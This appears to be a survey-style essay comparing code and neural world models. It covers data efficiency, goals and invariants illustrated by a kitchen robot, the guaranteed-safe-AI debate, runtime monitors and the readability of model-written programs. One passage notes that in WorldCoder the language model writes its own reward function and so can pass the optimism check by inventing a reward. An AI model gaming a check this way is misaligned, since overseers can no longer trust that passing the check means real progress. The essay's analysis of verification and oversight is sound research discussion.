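Neural world models can learn directly from pixels, whereas most code world models must be given the objects. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) presents a neural world model for Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Training took an hour and a half on one GPU, a quarter of DreamerV3's time. The model simulated 1.5 billion steps, or 15,000 for every real one. It needed little real data by the standards of reinforcement learning, but about 25 times as much as PoE-World, which started from a list of objects.

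Schwoebel and colleagues report that DreamerV3, learning from images, took 9,640 steps to first succeed at Minigrid's door-and-key task. Their program solved it without any data, but they had again supplied the rules.

The strongest recent results for robots use body measurements instead of pixels. Liao and colleagues trained a controller to copy recorded human movements in 9.8 hours on two GPUs, and it did not fail on any of 129,514 test motions. It also performed flips and a side roll on a real humanoid robot. By comparison, the program GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the Humanoid task barely improved on random play.

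Neural world models can need a lot of data. Singh examined a network that its developers say they trained on six million transitions. Neural models also show the mismatch between accuracy and planning performance that Dainese and colleagues found in programs. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on data from another simulator. All 18 then predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced controllers that could walk.

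Six and colleagues make the most direct comparison of data needs. Pinductor did about as well after three episodes of its own play as DreamerV3 did after 1,000, which they describe as up to 330 times better sample efficiency. Both also started with the same ten demonstrations, so the totals are 13 and 1,010 episodes, a ratio of about 78.

### The four costs in one table

A dash means that the study gives no figure or that the cost does not apply.

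| Study | System and task | Real experience | Calls to write the program | One simulated step | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dainese and colleagues | Program, CartPole | up to 1,000 steps | 10 | 50 µs | – |
| Ahmed and colleagues | WorldCoder, Atari | – | 30 | – | 46 ms |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PPO, Atari | up to 20 million steps | – | – | 76.5 µs |
| Schwoebel and colleagues | Program, software team | none, rules in text | – | 67 µs | 2.5 ms |
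| Schwoebel and colleagues | Language model, software team | none, rules in text | – | 3.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Six and colleagues | Pinductor, Minigrid | 13 episodes | – | – | – |
| Six and colleagues | DreamerV3, Minigrid | 1,010 episodes | – | – | – |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | PoE-World, Atari | up to 4,000 steps | $20 budget | – | – |
| *Simple, Good, Fast* | Neural model, Atari | 100,000 steps | – | about 4 µs, in batches | – |
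| Singh | Neural model, walking robot | 6 million steps | – | 953 µs, or 31 µs in batches | – |

Rows from different studies are not directly comparable because they differ in task, hardware and the form of the state. The 4 µs also includes training time and comes from a far faster machine than Singh's laptop. Rows from the same study are directly comparable, with some exceptions. In the software-team world, the language model searched less deeply than the program, and in Atari, WorldCoder and PPO did not reach the same scores.

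### Where the programs' data efficiency comes from

As with WorldCoder in Sokoban, much of the saving comes from information the language model has before it receives the first transition. It gets this information partly from the written description and partly from pretraining. In the software-team world, the description raised the result from 43 to 100 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that language models may have been trained on published solutions to the same problems. Dainese and colleagues recognized constants from public code in the CartPole program, although its logic was different.

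But prior knowledge alone is not enough. In Six and colleagues' experiments, programs from a single call won 8 per cent of episodes in the lava world and 5 per cent in the world with four rooms. The full process of testing, repair and further play raised these figures to 83 and 80 per cent. Whether a single call produces a correct program also depends partly on luck. When they sent the same request for the block-stacking task fifty times, only 36 per cent of the replies contained a correct program.

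The knowledge also need not be about the particular game. Replacing the names of object classes with generic labels had no detectable effect on Pinductor's programs, although withholding more of the environment's meaning hurt performance. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that general experience of how games work may be enough, though the models may have seen those games in training.

A ready-made symbolic state also saves data, because a model that starts from pixels must first discover the objects. But this can't explain the programs' whole advantage. PPO received the same symbolic states as WorldCoder and still needed far more steps, and Schwoebel and colleagues gave their network the same named quantities as their program. Step counts also leave out the work of preparing the state, such as correcting PoE-World's object detector by hand for each game.

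For a fairer test, researchers could also pretrain the neural world model on many other environments, give it the same symbolic states, and then count how many steps it needs in a new environment. None of the comparisons in the table does this.

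## Goals written as conditions on the program's state

A symbolic state reduces the data an agent needs, and it also lets a person state a goal exactly. In the corridor, the goal is the predicate `s["agent"] == FLAG`, which refers to a named field. A neural world model that learns from pixels has no such field, so the goal is usually a learned reward or a target image.

A prohibition can also be written as a predicate, called an invariant, that must hold in every reachable state. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the start.

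### A robot, a stove and a door

Suppose a household robot is in the kitchen with the stove on and the door to the hall closed. Its owner wants it to shut down the kitchen and spend the night in the hall. The action `stove` switches the stove on or off and works only in the kitchen. The action `door` opens or closes the door from either side, and `walk` takes the robot through the door if it is open. The robot's location, the door and the stove each have two possible values, which makes eight states. The last three columns of the table give the state that follows each action.

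| State | Robot | Door | Stove | `stove` | `door` | `walk` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | kitchen | closed | on | B | C | A |
| B | kitchen | closed | off | A | D | B |
| C | kitchen | open | on | D | A | E |
| D | kitchen | open | off | C | B | F |
| E | hall | open | on | E | G | C |
| F | hall | open | off | F | H | D |
| G | hall | closed | on | G | E | G |
| H | hall | closed | off | H | F | H |

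The owner writes a goal and a prohibition against leaving the stove on unattended:

```python
def goal(s):
    return s["stove"] == "off" and s["door"] == "closed"

def safe(s):
    return not (s["stove"] == "on" and s["robot"] == "hall")
```

The goal is true in states B and H, but the owner intended only H. The robot can reach B by switching off the stove, and then it stays in the kitchen all night. A computer can list the states that satisfy a predicate, but only the owner can say that B doesn't belong on the list. Adding `and s["robot"] == "hall"` to the goal leaves only H.

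The robot can reach H from A in four actions, for example with the plan `stove`, `door`, `walk`, `door`. One action leads to B or C, two to D or E, three to F or G, and four to H. WorldCoder's optimism constraint is the same kind of check, but in WorldCoder a language model also writes the reward function, so the language model can pass the check by inventing a reward.

The robot can reach a forbidden state, because `door` and then `walk` lead to E, where the stove is on and the robot is in the hall. A planner can discard every plan that passes through E or G. The owner can also add a rule to the robot's controller that blocks `walk` in the kitchen while the stove is on. With that rule, a new search finds only A, B, C, D, F and H, so the invariant holds in every reachable state. The only way into E from these states was to walk out of C, and the only way into G is from E.

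Being able to reach a goal doesn't guarantee reaching it. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains the difference with the operators of TLA+, a language for describing software designs. "Always P" means that P is true now and in every future state, and "eventually P" means that P is true now or in some future state. The robot can reach H, but "eventually H" is false of the system as a whole, because the robot could keep switching the stove on and off forever without reaching H.

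Searching every state works here because there are only eight. Each additional two-valued field doubles the number, so twenty fields give about a million states. Larger programs need either a proof that covers many states at once or a test on a sample of states, which can miss a forbidden one.

### A goal guessed from rewards

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, nobody tells the agent what the goal is. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, present an agent that guesses it. A language model keeps notes in plain language about what the objects do and what might complete a level. The system then turns its current guess into a predicate $\hat G$, which is 1 when true and 0 when false, and builds the reward function from it:

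$$\hat R(s,a,s')=r^0+(r^+-r^0)\,\hat G(s,a,s')$$

Here $r^0$ is the ordinary reward and $r^+$ is the reward for completing the level. In the game ft09, these are 0 and 1. Clicking a cell in that game changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and marked squares show which colour each neighbouring cell should have. In simplified form, the agent's predicate is:

```python
def goal(s):
    return all(colour(c, s) == required_colour(c, s)
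               for c in answer_cells(s))
```

It contains no coordinates, so it can also apply to later levels.

The agent keeps a predicate only if it agrees with all recorded rewards. If the predicate was true after some action but no reward followed, it must be wrong. A completed level supports the predicate but does not prove it. For example, if every marked square on the first level must be red, "every cell is red" explains the rewards as well as "every marked square has its required colour". The agent can tell which predicate is right only on a level that requires two colours.

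The planner can't start until the agent has completed one level, because the agent has no reward to learn from before then. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that the program predicts will lead to a reward. If a plan fails, the agent stops and uses the wrong prediction to repair the program or the goal.

If the planner finds no plan at all, the guessed goal may be wrong, or the program may lack a rule that the agent needs. OPINE-World therefore also counts what happens to each type of object after each action. In a deterministic game, mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked a condition. In one of the paper's examples, a player who tries to move right succeeds six times and stays put four times. The predicate "there is a wall to the right" splits these ten cases into two groups with one outcome each. The system scores the uncertainty of a group as

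$$1-\frac{k}{n+1},$$

where $k$ of its $n$ cases have the most common outcome. The two groups score 0.14 and 0.20, whereas the mixed group would have scored 0.45. The agent can then explore elsewhere.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 per cent on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. A reduced version without the counts scored 58.2 per cent and completed 12. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full version discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both put at least 96 per cent of the effects they discovered into their programs, so the reduced version did worse mainly because it had less evidence. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the full version scored 84.3 per cent, and Rodionov's best variant scored 65.64 per cent at the same setting. None of these experiments measured how often the guessed goal was wrong.

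When the goal comes with the task, the system has less to work out. On Minigrid's door-and-key task, with the same language model and the goal given in words, OPINE-World's first episode took 1.06 times as many actions as the best possible plan, while WorldCoder's took 2.45 times as many. But WorldCoder mastered Sokoban with two boxes in fewer episodes, averaging 12 compared with about 17 for OPINE-World.

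### Goals and invariants declared by a person

In the framework of Schwoebel and colleagues, a person declares the fields of the state, the actions, the rules in words, the objectives and the invariants. The language model writes only the transition function. A plan's score is a weighted sum of the objectives,

$$\sum_i w_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ measures how well the plan meets objective $i$ and $w_i$ is that objective's weight. The language model has no opportunity to invent a reward, but a mistake in the declared goal goes straight to the planner. In the software-team world, the weights make one shipped task worth two units of technical debt, and no recorded transition can show whether that is the trade the person wanted. (TheoryCoder's hand-written predicates have the same weakness.) The framework also includes a tuner that can adjust the weights automatically, but someone still has to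 decide what the tuner should optimize.

A weighted penalty can't replace a prohibition. If a plan lost 10 points for leaving a stove unattended and earned 1 for each finished task, it would score higher than a plan that turned the stove off whenever it finished at least eleven more tasks. An invariant that the stove is never on unattended rules that plan out, however many tasks it finishes.

Schwoebel and colleagues use invariants to test the program rather than the agent. The invariants are supposed to hold in every reachable state, but the test covers only a chosen set of situations. A condition such as "the number of bugs is never negative" works well as a test because a program that breaks it must be faulty. Testing with the kitchen's `safe` condition could reject a correct program, which lets the robot walk out with the stove on, and accept a false one in which this can't happen. A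 prohibition on the agent should restrict its plans, and the world model should keep the forbidden states so that the planner can identify what leads to them.

### From the program to the kitchen

The search proves that the robot, with its extra rule, never reaches E or G in the kitchen program. In the real kitchen, a person might switch the stove on after the robot has left, but the program has no action for that. The owner also cannot forbid the robot to leave a towel on the burner, because the state has no field for towels.

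If a world model has an independent 0.01 probability of being wrong at each step, a 50-step plan encounters at least one error with probability $1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use this kind of calculation to derive a guarantee. If an agent provably satisfies a condition for $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, the agent satisfies the condition in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The true probability may be higher, because many errors don't affect whether the condition holds. To guarantee a probability of 99 per cent over 50 steps, $\epsilon$ can be at most about 0.0002, or one wrong step in 5,000.

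But a deterministic program's errors are not independent, since they all come from its wrong rules. An error rate measured on random transitions therefore can't be used as $\epsilon$ when a planner chooses the actions, especially if the planner favors actions whose outcomes the program gets wrong, as planners did when rules were omitted.

Chance changes the condition itself. Suppose the stove's knob slips one time in 100 without the robot noticing. The robot then sometimes leaves while the stove is on, so "never" is false, and the owner has to ask for a limit on the probability instead:

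$$P(\text{an unsafe state occurs within time } t)\le p$$

A 0.01 risk of an unattended stove each evening adds up to a 97 per cent chance of at least one in a year. If the robot also checks the stove with a sensor that independently misses one burning stove in 100, the risk falls to 0.0001 per evening and 3.6 per cent per year.

Nobody knows the probability that a person will switch the stove on. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, and a check that covers every possibility. In the kitchen example, this adds a step from H to G, because someone can switch the stove on while the robot is in the hall. No rule about when the robot may walk can prevent that step, so the check correctly fails. The owner could install a stove that switches itself off, or accept a weaker condition, such as requiring the robot to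 return within a minute.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make AI systems safe with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. In the kitchen example, the table is the world model, the `safe` condition is the specification and the search is the verifier. The AI that produces the plan can remain a black box, because the verifier checks the plan.

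Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal includes world models that language models write as programs. They rank world models on a scale from level 0, which means having no model, to higher levels. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model derived from physical laws is at level 4. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

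They also require that an agent can satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. The goal H meets this requirement because the robot gains nothing more after reaching it. Conditions about harm are much harder to write. The paper's household robot example includes the condition "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but gives no predicate for harm. An easily measured substitute, such as "the stove is off", may indicate safety in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a planner optimizes for it.

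Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, we would have too little accurate data about the starting conditions to prove much about the real world. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly argues that the models needed for biology are far beyond current science.

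*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it can't infect people, without simulating a whole body. Ammann acknowledges that this test would also block some useful gene therapies and is beyond current capabilities. Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero, because the specification can contain probabilities.

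If the model of the kitchen is so vague that it allows people to do anything at any time, it is certain never to be wrong, but almost no condition can be proved from it. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds denies that models of complex domains can be both certain never to be wrong and precise enough to be useful, and asks for a working demonstration.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the monitor is a good idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. The proof here depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is, as the plan executor does in Rodionov's agents. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier needs to check only about two steps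 ahead to confirm that the backup could still recover. The kitchen robot's backup could go back and switch off the stove, but this approach helps only with harm that can be undone.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, as a more general defence, that accurate world models must be possible if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous. This doesn't follow, because an agent needs only one workable route to succeed, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. PoE-World's agent, for example, reached the key with a model that was usually wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

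The two sides are closer on where the method could work. Ammann considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that it suits closed, well-understood domains, but complains that advocates use those domains to show it is feasible while citing the dangers of general AI to show why it matters. Code world models have so far done best in similar settings, namely games and simulations with fixed, known rules.

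### Cheaper proofs

The verifier has improved more than any other part since 2024. Proving that software is free of certain errors used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

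The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every input up to a stated size, rather than only the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library could return a wrong answer and still meet these conditions.

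Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof. But the program does not check whether the formal model and the specification are right. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to model and what to prove.

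For the 123 libraries, the gap between model and reality is fairly narrow, because the proofs are about the compiled code that will run, and only the processor and operating system are modelled. In a code world model, the program is itself the model, here of a kitchen. The same methods could prove that a kitchen program with millions of states never leaves the stove unattended, but they could not show whether the real stove's knob slips one time in 100 or one time in 10,000. Someone would have to turn the knob thousands of times to find out.

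## What a person can learn by reading the program

Researchers often give readability as a reason to write world models as code. Tang and colleagues say that code lets people audit what an agent knows, because "programming languages are designed to be human-interpretable". *One Life to Learn* says that people can interpret, edit and verify models written as code. Neither paper tested these claims with readers. A program can also be good for one auditing purpose and poor for another. An auditor may want to predict what the program will do, find its mistakes, notice what it leaves out, or confirm that the agent relies on it.

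### A short program and a long one

The Sokoban program that Tang and colleagues print is easy to follow because its transition function has only about 50 lines and comments explain most of the steps. If the player pushes a box towards a wall, the code checks the cell beyond the box, finds the wall and leaves both player and box in place. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each move, adds 1 when a box reaches a target and adds 10 when every box is on a target. From these values, a reader can work out that the last push of a level earns 10.9.

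Even this prediction depends on code outside the two functions. The transition function moves the boxes in the state it receives instead of in a copy, and the reward function compares the old state with the new one. Unless the calling code makes a copy first, the two states are the same object, so the comparison finds no newly placed box and the last push earns 9.9.

PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, but a person can still learn something from a single rule. One rule that Piriyakulkij and colleagues print makes an idle player on a conveyor belt drift left. Another gives the vertical velocities of a jump to the right as −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. These add up to zero, so the player lands at the height it jumped from. Under constant gravity the velocities would change at a steady rate, but these don't, so the rule probably copies the shape of a recorded jump.

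A reader can't tell from any single line what the player will do next, because that also depends on the weights, which are not in the text of the rules.

OneLife's two conflicting laws for skeletons show how much a model's predictions can depend on the weights, even when the code stays the same. One law keeps a skeleton still, and the other makes it equally likely to stay still, move one step left or move one step right. Suppose that, after some added noise, the first law gives staying still a probability of 0.98 and each neighbouring position 0.01. The second law treats the three positions alike, so it cancels out. If the first law has a weight of 1, the model gives the skeleton a 98 per cent chance of staying still. The chance falls to 56 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 33 per cent with a weight of 0.

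### Errors on the page

Tang and colleagues print the final program for the Minigrid task with a locked door and a green box, along with earlier versions. In simplified form, the final rule for opening doors is:

```python
if doors and doors[0].color == agent.carrying.color:
    doors[0].state = "open"
```

The program compares the door's colour with that of the object the agent is carrying, but doesn't check that the object is a key, so a yellow ball would open a yellow door. If the agent tries to open the door with empty hands, the program crashes because there is no object whose colour it can read. An earlier version checked for a key, but GPT-4 dropped the check while correcting other details of how doors open. Comparing the two versions line by line would show the missing check, whereas someone who reads only the final version has to think of trying a ball.

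Names and comments can hide an error. Before the agent picks something up, the same program calls a function named `check_no_obstacle_between`, with a comment about checking for walls or doors in the way. The function's loop runs as many times as the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances. When both positions are in the same row or column, one of these distances is zero, so the loop never runs and the function reports a clear path. This is harmless while the agent reaches only into the next cell, but a later version that reused the function for a longer reach would ignore walls.

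Comments written by the language model may not match what the code does, so someone who reads only the comments can misunderstand the program. In OneLife, a comment limits the law for idle skeletons to those that "aren't otherwise engaged", but the law's precondition is always true. In PoE-World, comments say that the player's feet "must" align with the top of a platform, but the world model accepts any state that meets at least one of its constraints.

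### Rules that are not there

A missing rule is harder to spot than a wrong line because there is no code for the reader to check. For example, OneLife's law for the stone pickaxe looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that Crafter also requires a nearby table.

A specification can supply that knowledge. *BALROG* (2024), which tests language models on games, lists Crafter's actions and what each one needs. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) has a similar list. In both, every pickaxe and sword requires a nearby table, and the iron ones also require a furnace. A reader who compares either list with the law can find the gap in seconds. But neither list gives amounts, so a reader can't use them to confirm that a pickaxe uses exactly one piece of wood and one stone. And an agent usually learns a world model because nobody has such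 a list. The omitted tiebreak in the chess variant was just as hard to find without knowing the rule.

Branch coverage, which measures how much of a program's code a set of tests runs, does not help here, because a few tests can run every branch of the pickaxe law without the player leaving the table. Coverage is more useful for finding code that never runs. In the AlfWorld program that Tang and colleagues print, the transition function can't reach 12 of the 26 functions defined outside the classes. One of the 12 checks whether a container is open. Because nothing calls it, the agent can take an egg out of a closed fridge.

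The AlfWorld file also defines ten kinds of action, which gives a reader a small specification to check against:

| Action | What the printed program does |
|---|---|
| `goto` | Moves the agent |
| `open`, `close` | Opens or closes a container, even from another part of the house |
| `pickup` | Takes an object, even from a closed container or with full hands |
| `put` | Never works on an object the agent has picked up |
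| `cool` | Crashes on a coolable object if the agent is named "agent1", as in the paper's sample trajectories |
| `heat`, `use` | Returns no next state |
| `clean`, `examine` | Stops with an "unsupported action" error |

The fault in `put` is hard to find by reading, because the two lines that cause it are in separate functions and neither looks wrong. Picking up an object sets its location to `None`, but putting it down requires its location to match the agent's. Anyone who runs `pickup` and then `put` will see the problem immediately.

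*One Life to Learn* takes this approach further with more than 40 scripted scenarios. Many come in pairs, where one scenario supplies everything an action needs and the other leaves something out, such as the pickaxe needed to mine stone. A scenario with wood and stone but no table would expose the faulty law, but someone would have to think of testing that case.

A list of the recorded evidence for each law could help a reader decide which scenarios to write. OneLife could produce such a list, since it writes laws to explain particular recorded changes. If the player made every stone pickaxe in the list beside a table and never tried to make one elsewhere, a careful reader would know to test whether the table is necessary. The list might be empty for a law that the language model guessed from similar games.

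### Tests with human readers

No published study appears to have measured how well people can predict a code world model's behavior, check the model or correct it by reading the code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues state in their conference checklist that they did no research with human subjects. The graduate students who corrected GPT-4's planning models found dozens of errors, but their job was to supply corrections, and the study did not test how well they read the models.

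The closest controlled experiment concerns formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. The rules restricted the plans of a team playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. Each person judged 30 cases, with the rules shown as a formula, English text or a decision tree.

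People answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. They did not do significantly better with the English text than with the formulas, although they preferred the English. The rules were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols.

The pattern of errors matters more for auditing than the average score. Participants usually recognized good rules, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

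A Python transition function is probably easier to check than these rules. Its reader can follow one action at a time and run the code, while the participants had to consider every possible plan without running anything. The study is therefore a reason for caution about code world models, but its results can't be used to estimate how well people would check them. Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers example runs beside the rules, or asking them to choose between several versions, but tested neither idea. They also examined 25 earlier papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

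The evidence is more encouraging for policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions instead of predicting their results. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), people read and edited policies that performed poorly on three simulated robot tasks, and their edits improved performance. This shows that people can repair a short program when they know from a score that something is wrong, but an auditor often has no such score.

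Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, say that nobody had systematically evaluated how interpretable programmatic policies are. They propose an automatic measure in which a language model explains a program in words, and the original program's behaviour is compared with that of a program reconstructed from the explanation. Deliberately obscured programs consistently scored lower than the originals. But the measure doesn't test whether people understand the program, and a clearly written program with a false rule could score perfectly.

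### Beliefs held outside the program

Even someone who understands every line may not know everything the agent assumes. In PoE-World, many rules depend on whether two objects touch. The hand-corrected object detector determines what counts as touching, which a reader can't learn from a rule about touching a ladder. Similarly, OneLife's zombie law applies to zombies within an "update range" but doesn't give the distance. *PLANS* (2020), a paper on learning programs from demonstrations, warns that a program can come to depend on true-or-false conditions that nobody can interpret.

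The planner can also contain assumptions, which a person won't find by reading the world model. Early AlfWorld tests used a simpler formula to score the words a plan shared with the goal. The planner got stuck on plans that repeatedly picked up an alarm clock and went to the desk, because each repetition added more matching words.

Anyone auditing the program also has to check that the agent uses it. Tang and colleagues describe the printed AlfWorld program as an adequate model, but it can't put an object down after picking it up. Their agent completed tasks that end with putting an object somewhere, so it probably ran a different version. Rodionov's textual agents completed every public level of ARC-AGI-3 without maintaining a program, so an agent that does maintain one may still base its decisions on reasoning outside it.

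One way to check whether an agent relies on its program is to change a rule and see whether the agent's plan changes. If someone edits the corridor program so that the agent can walk through the locked door, an agent that relies on the program should head straight for the flag. If the agent still fetches the key, it is getting its information from somewhere else. This test requires a copy of the agent that can safely be given a false rule.

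### Compared with a neural network

A neural world model has no text to read, but people can watch its predictions or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal values whether, for example, a door is locked. A successful probe shows that those values contain the information, though the network may not use it to make predictions.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention that Diamond, a neural world model, sometimes lets a player walk through walls or teleport, even after training on almost 100 hours of observations. An auditor can't fix this by deleting a line of code. In WorldCoder's short program for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an auditor can find the false rule about firing bullets, delete it and rerun the recorded transitions to see whether anything else has changed. Finding a missing rule is harder in both kinds of model because the auditor has to know which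 situation to try.
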